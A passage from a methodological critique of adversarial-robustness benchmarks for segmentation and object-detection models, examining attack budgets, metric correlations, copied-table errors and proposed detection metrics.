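At 8/255, CosPGD reduced almost every segmentation model to an mIoU of nearly zero on all three datasets. The models aren't robust at this budget, but this floor effect makes it impossible to tell which is closest to being robust. The researchers therefore found no correlation between ReM at 8/255 and clean mIoU, and call such attacks "simply too strong to analyze correlations".

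The models' scores varied more under PGD and SegPGD, and scores under these attacks correlated strongly with each other. But a ranking based on these scores mainly shows which models resist weaker attacks, since CosPGD breaks nearly all the models within the same budget.

The models still differed in robustness under attacks limited by L2 norm. Large versions of SegFormer and InternImage kept some accuracy, and clean mIoU correlated strongly with ReM. The researchers describe the models as slightly more robust to this kind of attack, but much of the difference probably comes from the size of the perturbation budget.

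The paper gives the L2 budget as 64, without a unit. Its software reads "8" as 8/255, so 64 probably means 64 brightness steps. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 brightness values. If an attacker changes all of them by eight steps, which the other budget allows, the L2 norm is about 7,100. A budget of 64 is 111 times smaller. It would allow the attacker to change only 64 of those values by eight steps each, or every value by 0.07 of a step. (Two of the plot captions give the L2 budget as 8/255, which would be smaller still.)

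A small budget would also explain part of the correlation with clean mIoU. With a budget of zero, the attacked score equals the clean score and the correlation is perfect. A weak attack leaves much of the original ranking in place, so a high correlation doesn't necessarily mean better models are harder to attack.

Researchers would need budgets well below 8/255 to rank ordinary models under the per-pixel limit. Even 2/255 was nearly enough to break both networks in the Mask2Former check. Rony and colleagues instead measured the smallest successful perturbation, which avoids the problem because no single budget has to suit every model.

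Another option is to change only part of the image, as Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues do when testing segmentation models in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*. Such changes are less likely to push every score to zero, but an average over the whole image can hide a complete failure in one region.

### Correlations without coefficients

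For segmentation, the appendix of *SemSegBench & DetecBench* plots mIoU, mean class accuracy and pixel accuracy against each other. Mean class accuracy is the recall for each class, averaged over classes. There are separate plots for each condition:

| Task | Scores compared | Clean images | Under attack | Fog, blur and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | mIoU, class accuracy, pixel accuracy | yes | CosPGD, with both kinds of budget | average of 15 kinds |
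| Detection | mAP overall and for small, medium and large objects | yes | no | fog and low light |

The researchers call the correlations "very strong" for both tasks but give no coefficients. Their wording is a poor substitute, since they describe the relation between clean mAP and ReM for detectors as "a weak positive correlation" and, a page later, as "no correlation".

They also recorded detectors' AP at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, but the appendix doesn't correlate these scores with overall mAP. It therefore doesn't show whether a loose threshold and a strict one would rank detectors differently under an attack that misplaces boxes.

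The detection plots cover only clean and corrupted images, so they can't show whether the scores for different object sizes agree under attack. Even a perfect correlation under attack wouldn't show how far the scores fell. Suppose an attack reduces three detectors' mAP for small objects from 20%, 25% and 30% to 2%, 2.5% and 3%, so that all three now miss most small objects. The correlation with any other score would be the same as before, because dividing every value by ten doesn't affect it.

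The segmentation plots do cover attacks, but with the 8/255 budget nearly all the scores are close to zero. A model with an mIoU of 0.4% will probably have a higher class accuracy than one with 0.1%, so the points could fall close to a line even though both models have failed. The plots also lack the five Mask2Former networks that the benchmark lists for each dataset, because CosPGD doesn't work on Mask2Former.

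Each plot of results under attack uses only CosPGD, so it compares how the metrics rank models, not attacks. In tests by Croce and colleagues, the metrics often gave different rankings of attacks.

### Two defended models in a different order

A correlation across many models can be high simply because weak models score low on every metric and stronger ones score high. The best of the stronger models could still differ from one metric to another. The plots can't show whether it does, because none of the models listed for the benchmark has had adversarial training.

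The appendix does include a few adversarially trained models in a separate table, with results copied from other papers. Three of them are versions of PSPNet, one ordinary and two trained with defences called SAT and DDC-AT. Each cell gives mIoU and then mean class accuracy, in per cent, after ten attack steps at 8/255:

| PSPNet | CosPGD | SegPGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.13 / 0.40 | 1.88 / 5.36 | 4.14 / 12.22 |
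| SAT | 17.05 / 38.75 | 20.59 / 43.13 | 20.67 / 40.05 |
| DDC-AT | 23.04 / 41.02 | 25.40 / 42.72 | 26.90 / 45.27 |

Under SegPGD, the DDC-AT model scores almost five points higher than the other defended model on mIoU but slightly lower on class accuracy. The correlation between the two metrics across all three models is still 0.98, because the undefended model scores so far below the other two. With 18 undefended models at those same scores instead of one, the correlation would be 0.99.

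The two defended models differ by only 0.41 points in class accuracy, so they are roughly tied on that metric. Class accuracy counts a false positive only against the class that lost the pixel, while mIoU also counts it against the class that gained it. The SAT model therefore probably assigns too many pixels to some classes. The metrics also differ on the attacks against the SAT model, where SegPGD and BIM are practically equal by mIoU but BIM lowers class accuracy by three points more.

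A ten-step attack is a weak test, and stronger attacks might reduce both defended models' scores to zero, as they did for twelve of the models Halmosi and colleagues tested. The correlation plots also leave out image-wise mIoU, which can rank robust models very differently from class-wise mIoU.

The rest of the copied table also contains errors. It lists a clean class accuracy of 92.70% for a robust UPerNet by Croce and colleagues, but that is the model's *pixel* accuracy. Another row lists the same model under attack with an mIoU of 79.47%, higher than its clean 75.20%, and an accuracy of 48.60%. The 79.47% and 48.60% are almost certainly in the wrong columns. A reader who missed this would mistake a copying error for a disagreement between metrics.

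So mIoU alone may well be enough to rank undefended segmentation models, but the benchmark gives no good reason to drop the other metrics for robust models.

### Separate scores for finding and naming objects

By contrast, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) add two metrics to mAP in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, arguing that mAP doesn't isolate an attack's intended effect.

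The first addition, AP_loc, is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a box in the right place counts as correct whatever its name. The second is the Classification Success Ratio (CSR):

CSR = labelled objects found and correctly named / all labelled objects

If several boxes fit an object, only the most confident one counts. The earlier example of four cars and five boxes shows what the additions contribute:

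| Change to the list | Car AP | AP_loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Two most confident boxes removed | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.50 |
| Four false boxes added at 0.95 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 1.00 |
| Two most confident boxes renamed "bus" | 0.417 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Car AP is nearly the same after all three attacks, but each attack produces a different combination of AP_loc and CSR. CSR isn't quite independent of localisation failures, although Winter and colleagues describe it that way. A hidden object still counts in the denominator, so hiding two cars lowers CSR as much as mislabelling them. Dividing CSR by the share of objects detected under any label would fix this, giving 1.00 when two cars are hidden and 0.50 when two are mislabelled.

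They also found that the published budgets (ε) for attacks on detectors don't always mean the same thing. In EBAD, ε is the largest change allowed in the finished image, while in CAA it limits the change at each step. OSFD produces changes of up to 7 when ε is 5. The benchmark therefore measures the finished perturbation, using the L2 norm and LPIPS, an estimate of how different two images look to a person.

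Recent attacks transfer poorly to detectors based on transformers, such as DINO. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, where the attacker computes the perturbation on the detector itself, only a few transformer detectors, all with large Swin backbones, were more reliable than older designs. A ranking based on transfer attacks could therefore make transformer detectors look robust when they mainly resist attacks computed on other models.
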